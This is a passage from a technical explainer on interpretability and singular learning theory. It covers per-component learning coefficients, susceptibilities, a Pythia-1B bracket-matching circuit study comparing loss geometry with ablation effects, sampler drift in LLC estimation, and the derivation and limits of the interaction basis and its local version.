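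Vaintrob still thinks singularities matter in very small models, in highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks, and in low-dimensional parts of larger networks. He also considers the sampled estimate well grounded as a measure of how much room the weights have at a given scale. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that $\lambda$ in the limit controls generalization much more than it weakens the effective parameter count, which Bushnaq and colleagues defined at a finite tolerance for similar reasons. Exact symmetries reduce that count by the same amount at every tolerance, but the contribution of approximate degeneracies changes with the tolerance.

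## Loss geometry compared with circuits in a language model

The learning coefficient describes a whole network with one number, while interpretability researchers want to know what each part does. If the outputs depend on a part's computation, its weights should be able to change less without raising the loss than the weights of a part that does little. Researchers could then find the important parts of a network by measuring its loss, without reverse-engineering it.

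The duplicate units from the first section show how this can fail. If the first outgoing weight is fixed and the second, $a_2$, varies, the loss is $5a_2^2$ in the plain network (1 and 0) and $5(a_2+100)^2$ in the inflated one (101 and −100). Moving $a_2$ away from its current value by the same amount therefore raises the loss equally in both. Yet deleting the second unit changes nothing in the plain network and ruins the inflated one. An *ablation*, which removes a part of the network to test its effect, can therefore pick up phantom structure that the shape of the loss does not reflect.

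### Varying one component

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of the LLC for a single component, such as an attention head. They hold all the other weights at their trained values and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the component's own weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The *weight-refined LLC* is

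$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)},$$

the number of extra bits it takes to specify the component's weights when the tolerance halves. To estimate it, they run the usual SGLD sampler but apply its steps only to the component's weights.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They sorted the heads by behaviour. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Other heads attend to the previous or the current token. The rest are *multigram heads*, and ablating them mostly harms the prediction of tokens that often occur together. They then plotted each head's weight-refined LLC over training and grouped the curves by shape. The groups matched the types of head.

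In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams had higher coefficients, while induction and bracket-matching heads had lower ones. A low coefficient there seems to mean that a head's algorithm is simple, not that the head is unimportant.

They also varied the data used to measure the loss. Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same coefficient, but when the loss was measured on computer code, one had a much higher coefficient. Ablating that head did the most harm on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which fits a specialization in code.

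Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate for transformers, though they believe the estimates rank the heads correctly. They also say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently without the full training curves, so the method may be less useful when only a model's final weights are available.

### Susceptibilities

A related method asks which data a component responds to. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, imagine shifting the data distribution slightly, for example towards legal text, and ask how the expected loss from varying one component would change. They call the rate of change a *susceptibility*. It doesn't require training on the shifted data, because it equals a covariance over weights sampled around the trained ones. For a token $y$ that follows a context $x$,

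$$\chi_{(x,y)} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{(x,y)}(w)-L(w)\,\big],$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on that token, and only the component's weights vary.

Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the sign. If the result is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make this token less likely, so the head normally supports the prediction. If the result is positive, the head normally works against the prediction.

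Baker and colleagues computed these values for the heads of the same two-layer model on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The dominant pattern follows word boundaries, is almost the same for every head, and explains 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explains only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separates the induction heads, and the first-layer heads that feed them, from all the others. The same split appeared in four training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident. An even smaller pattern corresponds, though less clearly, to the heads that match brackets. Baker and colleagues name the sampler as their main limitation, since researchers know little about how its settings affect the results.

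### A circuit found by interventions alone

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) describe their work as the first test of whether loss geometry and circuits agree in a pretrained language model. They used Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and 154 published training checkpoints. It has 144 components, made up of eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers.

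The task is to close nested brackets. After `( [ ]`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be `)`. A known algorithm solves it by keeping a stack of unmatched openers, so each of the algorithm's intermediate variables has an exact value that researchers can look for inside the model. With four bracket types, the final model predicts the correct closer about 60% of the time. Most of its errors are predictions of an opening bracket, which is often legal too. Among the four closers, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

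Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without using any geometry. They ablated each component, then started from an ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct closer over an incorrect one. Attention patterns and further interventions gave 26 components a role in one of five stages (layers count from zero):

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
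| Encode the current token | all of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads |
| Read the required bracket type | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Map the type to a closer | MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13–15 |

To check the roles, they took the outputs of the components that write the stack and removed the 24 directions that encode it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

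### A weight change is an activation patch

To study the loss geometry, they change one component's weights by $u$, measured in units of the typical size of the weights in each matrix. Their behavioural loss $K_c(u)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

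*Activation patching* replaces a component's output while the network runs. Let $\Delta o_c(x;u)$ be the change in the component's output on input $x$ after its weights change by $u$. Then

$$p_{\theta(u)}(\cdot\mid x) = p_{\theta^*}^{\,\text{patch}[\Delta o_c(u)]}(\cdot\mid x).$$

The left side is the prediction of the network with altered weights. The right side is the prediction of the original network after adding $\Delta o_c$ to the component's output. They are equal because the component's weights affect the rest of the network only through that output.

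This identity lets us describe both interventions and loss geometry in terms of changes to the weights. Ablating a component by setting its output to zero is the same as setting its output weights to zero, which is a single large change $u$. The learning coefficient describes how $K_c$ behaves for small changes. The identity doesn't hold for every patch, because a single change to the weights would have to produce the patched outputs on all inputs.

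### Counting constrained directions

The Hessian of $K_c$ at the trained weights is the *Fisher information matrix* of the component. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, and let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of this matrix. In the LLC estimator, write $\tau$ for $n\beta$ and let a Gaussian of width $r$ keep the draws near the trained weights. Along eigenvector $i$ the draws have variance $1/(\tau\mu_i + 1/r^2)$, so the average loss from that direction is half of $\mu_i$ times this variance. Multiplying by $\tau$ and adding up the directions gives the estimate

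$$q(\tau,r) = \frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is a *soft rank*, a count in which weakly constrained directions contribute fractions. For eigenvalues of 100, 1, 0.01 and 0, the estimate is 0.75 when $\tau r^2$ is 1, about 1.2 when it is 100 and about 1.5 when it is 10,000. The last value is about half the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is the LLC of a quadratic loss. When $\tau r^2$ is very small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, the *Fisher trace*, which a few steep directions can dominate.

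In Pythia-1B, the estimated count did not level off as $\tau r^2$ increased. Each tenfold increase between $10^4$ and $10^6$ raised it about fourfold, and it rose faster beyond $10^6$. As in the trained classifiers described earlier, the eigenvalues have no gap between constrained and free directions.

### Geometry against causal effects

Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect as the KL divergence produced by ablating it. For each component, they calculated the partial rank correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in this effect from one checkpoint to the next. This correlation compares orderings after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Its median over the 144 components was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of them. The results were similar when they retested 33 components on an independent set of input strings.

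But most of this is a trend across the whole model. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components gave a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was also nearly as high for components outside the circuit (0.49) as for those in it (0.56), so the Fisher trace alone would not have revealed the circuit.

Other measures were more specific to the component:

| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
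|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft rank at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$ | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlations are medians for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and the last two rows also adjust for the Fisher trace.

The *gain Fisher* is the curvature of the loss with respect to $g$ when the component's whole output is multiplied by $1+g$. Its correlation of 0.97 mainly shows that small and complete ablations agree, because multiplying an output by 0.95 is itself a mild ablation.

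The soft rank is less like an ablation. Its correlation was only 0.09 for components in the circuit, where it would have been most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that when a circuit component becomes more important, its effect grows along directions that were already constrained, which makes the loss steeper but adds little to the count of constrained directions.

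A component's Fisher trace also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints to measure what changed the trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the layers before it for 35%, and everything else, mainly the layers after it, for 44%.

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and ablation effects ranked the components similarly on the bracket task, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, with only 177 positions to score, the correlation was 0.16. Both correlations also depend on how one measures distance in weight space. Perturbing every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical size of its matrix, raised them to 0.86 and 0.56, though this also changed the overall size of the perturbations.

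The dependence on units is an example of the invariance problem. Measuring weights relative to their matrix's typical size removes the effect of doubling one matrix and halving another, but other changes of basis inside a head can still alter the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues point out that the gain Fisher is invariant under all changes that preserve the component's input–output function.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

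An LLC estimate describes the neighbourhood of the trained weights only if the sampler stays near them. Ji and colleagues checked this for five components and the full model at four checkpoints. With the settings they had used to sweep all components and checkpoints, SGLD moved the weights by a median of 4.8 times their typical size. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the sampled models had lost nearly all their ability to do the task.

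The cause is the noise that SGLD adds to every weight. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$, this noise alone moves a weight by about $\sqrt{\eta s}$, which is 0.063 for 160 steps of size 0.000025. The loss gradient was about 100,000 times weaker than the noise at each step, so it could not hold the weights in place.

The standard settings of the sampler's reference software didn't fix this. The weights still moved by three to seven times their typical size, and none of the runs ended in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. At the smaller step size, the sampler also fine-tuned the model on the test strings, which pushed the average loss below its starting value and made most of the estimates negative. Keeping the runs in the region required such a strong pull towards the trained weights that the loss gradient hardly mattered. The sampler then drew random perturbations around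 the trained weights, and their average loss gives the Fisher trace instead of a count.

The problem can produce a misleading training curve. If the sampler leaves the model with about the same high loss at every checkpoint, the excess loss, and so the estimate, rises whenever the trained model's loss falls. For the full model, the correlation between the estimate and the loss was −0.99 over all checkpoints. It was much weaker after step 2,000, so the loss does not fully explain the estimate.

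Researchers have published LLC estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues didn't rerun those studies, whose samplers may have stayed closer to the trained weights. Until somebody checks, it's unclear whether the estimates describe how tightly a model's weights are constrained or how the model fails after large random damage. The problem doesn't undermine the tests on deep linear networks, where Lau and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact values. It also doesn't show that the results for two-layer transformers are wrong, since Ji and colleagues didn't test those models.

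### What the coefficient adds to curvature

Ji and colleagues stayed near the trained weights by drawing small random perturbations directly and limiting how far any matrix could move. They kept only perturbations that changed the predictions by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and accuracy by at most two percentage points.

In this region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The cubic terms cancel between positive and negative perturbations, so the leading correction is quartic in the perturbation's size. At $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, this quartic term contributed a median of 0.03% to the LLC estimate, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the Fisher eigenvalues. The quartic term correlated with the results of the sampler that left the region, but it did not correlate positively with the components' causal effects.

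In this experiment, estimating the LLC by sampling therefore added almost no information beyond ordinary curvature. The soft rank contained information that the Fisher trace lacks, but it can be computed from the Fisher eigenvalues without sampling. The experiment covers one model and one synthetic task, and it doesn't rule out higher-order effects at other tolerances or in other models.

In principle, the learning coefficient can detect backup components that curvature misses. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output $f = a + b - ab$ at $a = b = 1$, which stays at 1 if either weight is set to zero but drops to 0 if both are. With $u = a-1$ and $v = b-1$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. This is the same form as the crossing-lines loss in the previous section, which has a zero Hessian but a learning coefficient of 1/2.

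In Pythia-1B at step 32,000, ablating the eight layer-0 heads one at a time lowered the model's preference for the correct closer by a total of 0.08, while ablating all eight together lowered it by 2.80. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). At the final checkpoint, a joint LLC estimate for the group was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. This suggests that the heads share some constrained directions, but it does not measure how much the model depends on the group.

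Ji and colleagues also measured how changing one component alters the network's response to changing another, which the Fisher matrix does not capture. For 43 pairs of circuit components, this measure had a median partial correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the part of the joint ablation effect that the separate ablations did not explain, compared with 0.05 for matched pairs of other components. The difference held on three independent sets of strings, but the correlation is too weak to identify a circuit's backups on its own.

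## The interaction basis, step by step

Measures of loss geometry score each component but leave the network in its original coordinates, with any phantom structure intact. Bushnaq and colleagues propose changing the coordinates. Their *interaction basis* gives each layer's activations new axes, chosen by how much the activations vary along each direction across the data and how strongly the output responds to that direction.

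### Two assumptions that split the Hessian

The derivation starts from the Hessian of the behavioural loss, the Gram matrix of the weight gradients $J_{ki}h_j$. For two weights, the second of which may be in another layer (marked with a prime), its entry is proportional to

$$\frac1n\sum_x h_j(x)\,h'_{j'}(x)\sum_k J_{ki}(x)\,J'_{ki'}(x).$$

For GPT-2 Small this matrix has more than $10^{16}$ entries, so nobody can search it directly for zero eigenvalues. Bushnaq and colleagues simplify it with two assumptions. They assume that weights in different layers don't interact, which sets all the entries between layers to zero. They also assume that, within a layer, activations and Jacobians are independent over the data, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. What remains for each layer is

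$$G_{jj'}K_{ii'}, \qquad G = \frac1n\sum_x h h^\top, \qquad K = \frac1n\sum_x J^\top J.$$

If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\gamma$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$, then the weight change $vu^\top$ has eigenvalue $\gamma\kappa$, up to a constant factor. This eigenvalue is zero when the activations have no component along $u$ or the output does not respond to changes along $v$.

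The approximation comes from K-FAC, a method that Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training with an easily computed estimate of curvature.

The approximation can miss free directions but doesn't produce false ones. A zero eigenvalue of $G$ or $K$ means that $J(x)\,D\,h(x) = 0$ on every training input for the corresponding weight change $D$, so the exact Hessian is also zero in that direction. Treating layers separately misses the rescaling of a ReLU unit, because that changes two weight matrices at once. The independence assumption misses cases where activations and gradients are never large together. Suppose a unit has activation 1 and Jacobian 0 on one input, and activation 0 and Jacobian 1 on another. The exact average of $h^2J^2$ is 0, but the product of the averages of $h^2$ and $J^2$ is $\frac12\cdot\frac12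 = \frac14$.

In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured how much error these assumptions add to influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction. In small tanh networks that classify images of digits, most of the error came from the eigenvalues, which K-FAC computes as products of two averages. A known correction keeps K-FAC's axes but replaces the eigenvalues with the average squared gradient measured along each axis. The interaction basis has no such correction, and Bushnaq and colleagues themselves call the two assumptions strong.

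### The algorithm

$G$ describes a layer's activations, but $K$ describes the next layer's preactivations. To compare them in the same coordinates, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the Jacobians back through the weight matrix, which gives the Gram matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the activations:

$$M_{jj'} = \frac1n\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_j}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_{j'}}, \qquad M = W^\top K W.$$

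A direction has zero $M$ if the weight matrix ignores it or if the output never responds to its effect on the next layer. The goal is a set of axes in which $G$ and $M$ are both diagonal. Two symmetric matrices rarely share eigenvectors, so a rotation alone won't do, and the algorithm has to stretch the space too:

1. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of $G$ and drop the directions whose eigenvalue is zero.
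2. Divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. This step, called *whitening*, turns $G$ into the identity matrix, and further rotations leave it that way.
3. Compute $M$ in the whitened coordinates, rotate to its eigenvectors and drop the directions whose eigenvalue is zero.
4. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$.

In matrix form, if $D$ holds the eigenvalues of $G$ and $\Lambda$ those of the whitened $M$, and $U$ and $V$ are the two rotations, the new coordinates are

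$$\hat h = \Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,D^{-1/2}\,U\,h.$$

The earlier layer has $h_3 = h_1 + h_2$ and training activations $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Here the output is a weighted sum of the activations with weights $(1,0,0)$, so it equals 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. Step 1 drops the unused direction $(1,1,-1)$. After step 2 the activations are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the output is half the sum of the two coordinates. Every entry of $M$ is then $\frac14$, and its eigenvalues are $\frac12$ and 0. Step 3 keeps only the axis $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, on which the activations are $\sqrt2$ and 0. Step 4 multiplies these by $\sqrt{1/2}$, giving 1 and 0.

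The three units have been reduced to one feature, which equals the output. If the weights are $(6,5,-5)$ instead, the output on each of the two inputs stays the same. It is still half the sum of the whitened coordinates, so the rest of the calculation does not change, and the strong excitation and inhibition in that row do not affect the new basis.

The original formula for step 4 is ambiguous because its notation for the pseudoinverse of $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ stands for division in the whitening formula, so a reader could conclude that step 4 divides by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The companion paper *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) settles the question by multiplying by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so that a feature's size reflects how much it matters for later layers. (One of the paper's equations puts the scaling before the rotation, but its pseudocode rotates first.)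 After the multiplication, the mean square of feature $i$ is $\lambda_i$, and $M$ is the identity.

Engineers use nearly the same construction, called *balanced truncation*, to simplify models of fluid flow. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022), Otto, Padovan and Rowley apply it to nonlinear systems, with the system's states in the role of activations. They choose a scaling that makes both matrices equal to $\Lambda^{1/2}$, but the directions are the same. They also prove that if the states have a Gaussian distribution, the best approximation that uses only the kept directions has a mean squared error of at most the sum of the dropped $\lambda_i$. ReLU activations, many of which are exactly zero, aren't Gaussian, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them, though Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds for many other distributions.

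### Why linear changes of coordinates don't matter

Suppose we rewrite a layer's activations as $Rh$ for some invertible matrix $R$ and change the outgoing weights from $W$ to $WR^{-1}$. The output stays the same, and the two Gram matrices become

$$G \to R\,G\,R^\top, \qquad M \to R^{-\top} M R^{-1}.$$

Neither matrix keeps its eigenvalues, but in the product the inner factors cancel:

$$GM \;\to\; R\,G\,R^\top R^{-\top} M R^{-1} = R\,(GM)\,R^{-1}.$$

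If $v$ is an eigenvector of $GM$, then $Rv$ is an eigenvector of the new product with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of $GM$ are the $\lambda_i$ from step 3, because whitening turns $G$ into the identity and $GM$ into the whitened $M$.

The features don't change either. Each feature is a weighted sum $c_i h$, where the row vector $c_i$ satisfies

$$c_i\,GM = \lambda_i c_i, \qquad c_i\,G\,c_i^\top = \lambda_i.$$

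The first condition fixes the direction of $c_i$, unless another eigenvalue equals $\lambda_i$, and the second fixes its length. In the new coordinates, $c_iR^{-1}$ satisfies both conditions, and $c_iR^{-1}(Rh) = c_ih$. So each feature has the same value in both coordinate systems on every training input, up to a sign. Bushnaq and colleagues prove the same result differently, by showing that any two whitened versions of a layer differ only by a rotation or reflection, which step 3 undoes.

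We can check the construction on the example head whose value and output matrices multiply to $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$. If we treat its two internal coordinates as the layer and whiten the inputs, then $G = W_VW_V^\top$ and $M = W_O^\top W_O$.

| | $G$ | $M$ | $GM$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 9 and 1 |
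| Version with a −3 | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}9&-9\\-9&10\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}9&-8\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 9 and 1 |

Both versions give the features $3x_1$ and $x_2$, and the apparent inhibition is gone. Weight decay would only make $G$ and $M$ equal, which still allows rotations within the head. Diagonalizing both matrices removes those rotations too.

Control engineers rely on the same cancellation. *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2007) finds its coordinates from the eigenvectors of a product of two such matrices, because the product doesn't depend on how one measures lengths and angles in the state space.

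The proof covers reorderings and rescalings of hidden units, changes of basis inside an attention head and rotations of the residual stream. It also covers a data-dependent change, the mixing of two synchronized ReLU units with a nonnegative matrix $C$. This change is also linear, since it turns the units' activations $h$ into $Ch$ on every training input. In the earlier example, one network added $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ and the other used only $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)$. Both have a single feature, equal to $z_1+z_2$ when the units are on and 0 when they are off.

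The invariance can fail on new inputs if $G$ has a zero eigenvalue. Suppose two units always have equal activations on the training data. Step 1 then projects any activation onto the line through $(1,1)$, so the feature is proportional to $(h_1+h_2)/2$. If we double the first unit's activation and halve its outgoing weight, the line passes through $(2,1)$, and the feature, written in terms of the original activations, is proportional to $(4h_1+h_2)/5$ with the same constant. The two expressions agree whenever $h_1=h_2$, but for a new activation $(1,0)$ they equal $\frac12$ and $\frac45$. The two networks give the same output on that input, so the difference comes only from the projection.

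### Linear networks

In a network without activation functions, the interaction basis amounts to a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Let $A$ be the product of all the weight matrices before a given layer and $B$ the product of those after it, so the activations are $Ax$ and the output is $BAx$. If the inputs are again whitened, then $G = AA^\top$ and $M = B^\top B$.

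Let $BA = P\Sigma Q^\top$ be the decomposition of the whole network, and let $p_i$ be column $i$ of $P$. The row vector $c_i = p_i^\top B$ satisfies the two conditions above, with $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$:

$$c_i\,GM = p_i^\top(BA)(BA)^\top B = \sigma_i^2\,p_i^\top B, \qquad c_i\,G\,c_i^\top = \sigma_i^2.$$

Feature $i$ is therefore $p_i^\top BAx$, the $i$-th principal component of the network's output. It is the same in every layer, because $A$ and $B$ change from one layer to the next but $BA$ does not. In the new coordinates, every weight matrix becomes the identity, so each feature connects only to its counterpart in the next layer. If step 4 had divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, the hidden features would no longer match those of the output.

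For a linear network, this is the simplest possible description. But in any network with a linear output layer, the features of the last hidden layer are also the principal components of the output, however the hidden units compute them, so the basis at that layer gives no information beyond the outputs.

### Do fewer parameters mean fewer interactions?

Bushnaq and colleagues hope that removing degeneracy will also leave fewer connections to explain. To support this, they construct a different representation in which each free direction that comes from dependent activations or synchronized units removes at least one interaction between adjacent layers.

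When activations are dependent, the construction rewrites one unit in terms of the others. If $h_3 = h_1+h_2$ on the data, a row of weights $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ can become $(w_1+w_3,\,w_2+w_3,\,0)$, which turns $(6,5,-5)$ back into $(1,0,0)$. Doing this for every unit in the next layer disconnects $h_3$ and sets one weight to zero for each free direction that the dependence created. All equivalent rows give the same result, but that result depends on which unit we disconnect, and the choice is arbitrary. If we disconnect $h_1$ instead, both $(1,0,0)$ and $(6,5,-5)$ become $(0,-1,1)$.

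The step for synchronized units is weaker. Let $W$ be the square block of weights that connects $s$ synchronized units to $s$ units in the previous layer. Bushnaq and colleagues change the coordinates of the synchronized units by $C = W^{-1}$. This turns the block into the identity, so $s(s-1)$ of its weights are zero, one for each free direction beyond the ordinary rescalings. Their argument assumes that applying $C$ before the ReLU gives the same result as applying it afterwards, which holds if $C$ has no negative entries. They don't show that $W^{-1}$ meets this condition, and it usually won't. For a $2\times2$ block of random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the inverse has no negative entries in one case out of sixteen.

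Let the block be $W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, so the two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, and let the training inputs be $(2,1)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(2,-3)$. Both units are on for the first two inputs and off for the third, so they are synchronized. The inverse of $W$ is $C = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. On the input $(-1,2)$ the activations are $(1,2)$, and applying $C$ to them gives $(-1,2)$. Applying $C$ before the ReLU gives $(0,2)$.

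The construction works if $C$ comes after the ReLU. All units in the block share the on/off multiplier $r(x)$, so their new coordinates are $r(x)z_1$ and $r(x)z_2$ whatever the signs in $C$. The weight from $z_2$ to the first coordinate is now zero, but the two still interact because $r(x)$ depends on $z_2$. For example, changing the input from $(2,1)$ to $(2,-3)$ changes only $z_2$, yet the first coordinate drops from 2 to 0. A measure based on derivatives would not detect this interaction, because the derivative of $r(x)z_1$ with respect to $z_2$ is zero except where $r(x)$ switches.

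The argument for dependent activations and the count of absent weights still hold, but neither concerns the interaction basis itself. Bushnaq and colleagues offer the construction only as a first example and say it is hard to extend to approximate dependences. They prove that the interaction basis separates the connections between layers when those layers are linear, but don't know whether it does so in general.

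### The local version

Computing $M$ requires the derivatives of the final output with respect to every layer. The *local interaction basis* (LIB), from the companion paper, needs only derivatives between adjacent layers. It starts at the final layer, whose features are the principal components of the output, centred but not rescaled. It then works backwards. At each layer, the first two steps are the same as before, except that they subtract the average activation first. For the third step, $M$ comes from the derivatives of the next layer's features, which the algorithm has already found:

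$$M_{jj'} = \frac1n\sum_x\sum_i \frac{\partial \hat h^{\,\text{next}}_i}{\partial \tilde h_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat h^{\,\text{next}}_i}{\partial \tilde h_{j'}},$$

where $\tilde h$ stands for the whitened activations. This is equivalent to stacking the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and taking its right singular vectors as the new axes.

Information about the output still reaches the early layers, because each layer's features are already scaled by their importance to later layers, and features with no influence have been removed. The invariance also holds, because if the next layer's features don't depend on the coordinates, a linear change to this layer transforms $M$ just as before. The argument repeats layer by layer from the output backwards.

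However, the local and global versions can give different results. Suppose a direction affects the next layer only on some inputs, and the next layer affects the output only on other inputs. The global $M$ is zero along this direction, but the local version keeps the direction because it averages over the data at each layer separately.

The method uses singular vectors to try to make the connections between layers sparse. For a single input, they give the sparsest possible connections between two layers, since each direction affects only one direction in the next layer. But the Jacobian varies across a dataset, and the method has to use the same directions for every input. The companion paper calls its choice a guess and doesn't prove that it gives the sparsest connections.

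By default, the code treats an eigenvalue of $G$ as zero only if it is below $10^{-15}$, so approximate dependences stay in the basis as extra features. Those with little effect on the next layer are small after step 4.

The method requires each layer to depend only on the one before, so in a transformer, a layer's activation vector has to include the residual stream as well as the outputs of the attention heads or MLP that run alongside it. Activations at one token can also affect later tokens, so the number of derivatives grows with the square of the text length. To save computation, the companion paper adds up the outputs at all positions with random signs and differentiates the sum. This is exact for MLP layers, which treat tokens separately, and approximate for attention. In layer normalization, every feature affects the variance that divides all the others, so the variance has its own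 coordinate outside the basis.

### A graph of interactions

The basis supplies the features, and the next step is to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. The features are the nodes of the *interaction graph*, and these strengths are its edges.

Derivatives alone describe only small changes, so the companion paper uses *integrated gradients*. This method averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the actual activation and multiplies the average by the size of the feature. If $F_i$ computes feature $i$ of the next layer, the contribution of feature $j$ on input $x$ is

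$$A_{ij}(x) = \hat h_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \hat h_j}\big(\alpha\,\hat h(x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

For example, if $F = \hat h_1\hat h_2$ and the activations are 2 and 3, each feature gets an attribution of 3, and the attributions sum to 6, the value of $F$. Ablation would attribute all 6 to each feature, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero. When ReLU is the only nonlinearity, the derivative is constant along the line, so a single evaluation is enough. The companion paper uses the same shortcut as an approximation for smoother functions such as GELU.

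The case for this method is in Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from the organization where the main developers of the basis worked. It lists four requirements that many researchers accept:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- The attributions add up to the value they explain.
- A feature on which the value doesn't depend gets zero.
- The attributions of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the attributions.

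These four requirements leave a family of methods, which integrate along different paths. The post adds a fifth requirement, that if we rotate the axes so that the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, because the others are inactive. The post sketches a proof that only the straight path satisfies all five.

The starting point of the line is still a free choice. Zero and the average activation are both natural candidates, but the average can be inconsistent between layers. If the input to a ReLU is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$, but the average output is ½. Attributions that start from the average input then don't add up to the output's distance from its own average. Apollo Research has no principled way of choosing a starting point.

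In the comments on the post, a sceptic questioned whether attributions should have to add up, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the starting point. One reply was that attributions with no bound on their total hardly count as attributions. Integrated gradients also take less computation for graphs between whole layers. With $d$ features in each layer, measuring every pair by ablation takes $d^2$ runs of the network, while integrated gradients need a number of backward passes proportional to $d$.

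To get one edge per pair, the companion paper takes the root mean square over the data:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

Squaring prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but the edges no longer sum to a meaningful quantity. Rescaling a source feature leaves its outgoing edges unchanged, because the factor cancels between $\hat h_j$ and the derivative. Rescaling a target feature does change the edges into it, and since step 4 scales up important features, the edges into them are larger. If step 4 had divided instead of multiplying, those edges would have been the smallest.

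### Freedom that remains

When two eigenvalues of $GM$ are equal, any rotation of the two features is as good as the original pair. For example, a head with $W_OW_V = \mathrm{diag}(3,3)$ and whitened inputs has no preferred axes. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but when two eigenvalues are close, a slightly different sample of data can rotate the features by a large angle.

The basis also doesn't show whether units are synchronized. A layer of eight ReLU units gives eight features whether the units always switch together or switch independently, provided all their directions vary and affect the output. The effective parameter count would differ between these two cases, so the basis falls short of the fully invariant representation that Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture.

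The interaction basis doesn't account for nonlinear changes of coordinates. If two networks compute the same outputs but no matrix relates their intermediate values, their interaction bases will generally differ. The method also can't find more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The companion paper assumes this limit holds, though it notes that language models may represent many more features.

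## Modules and the tests of the local interaction basis

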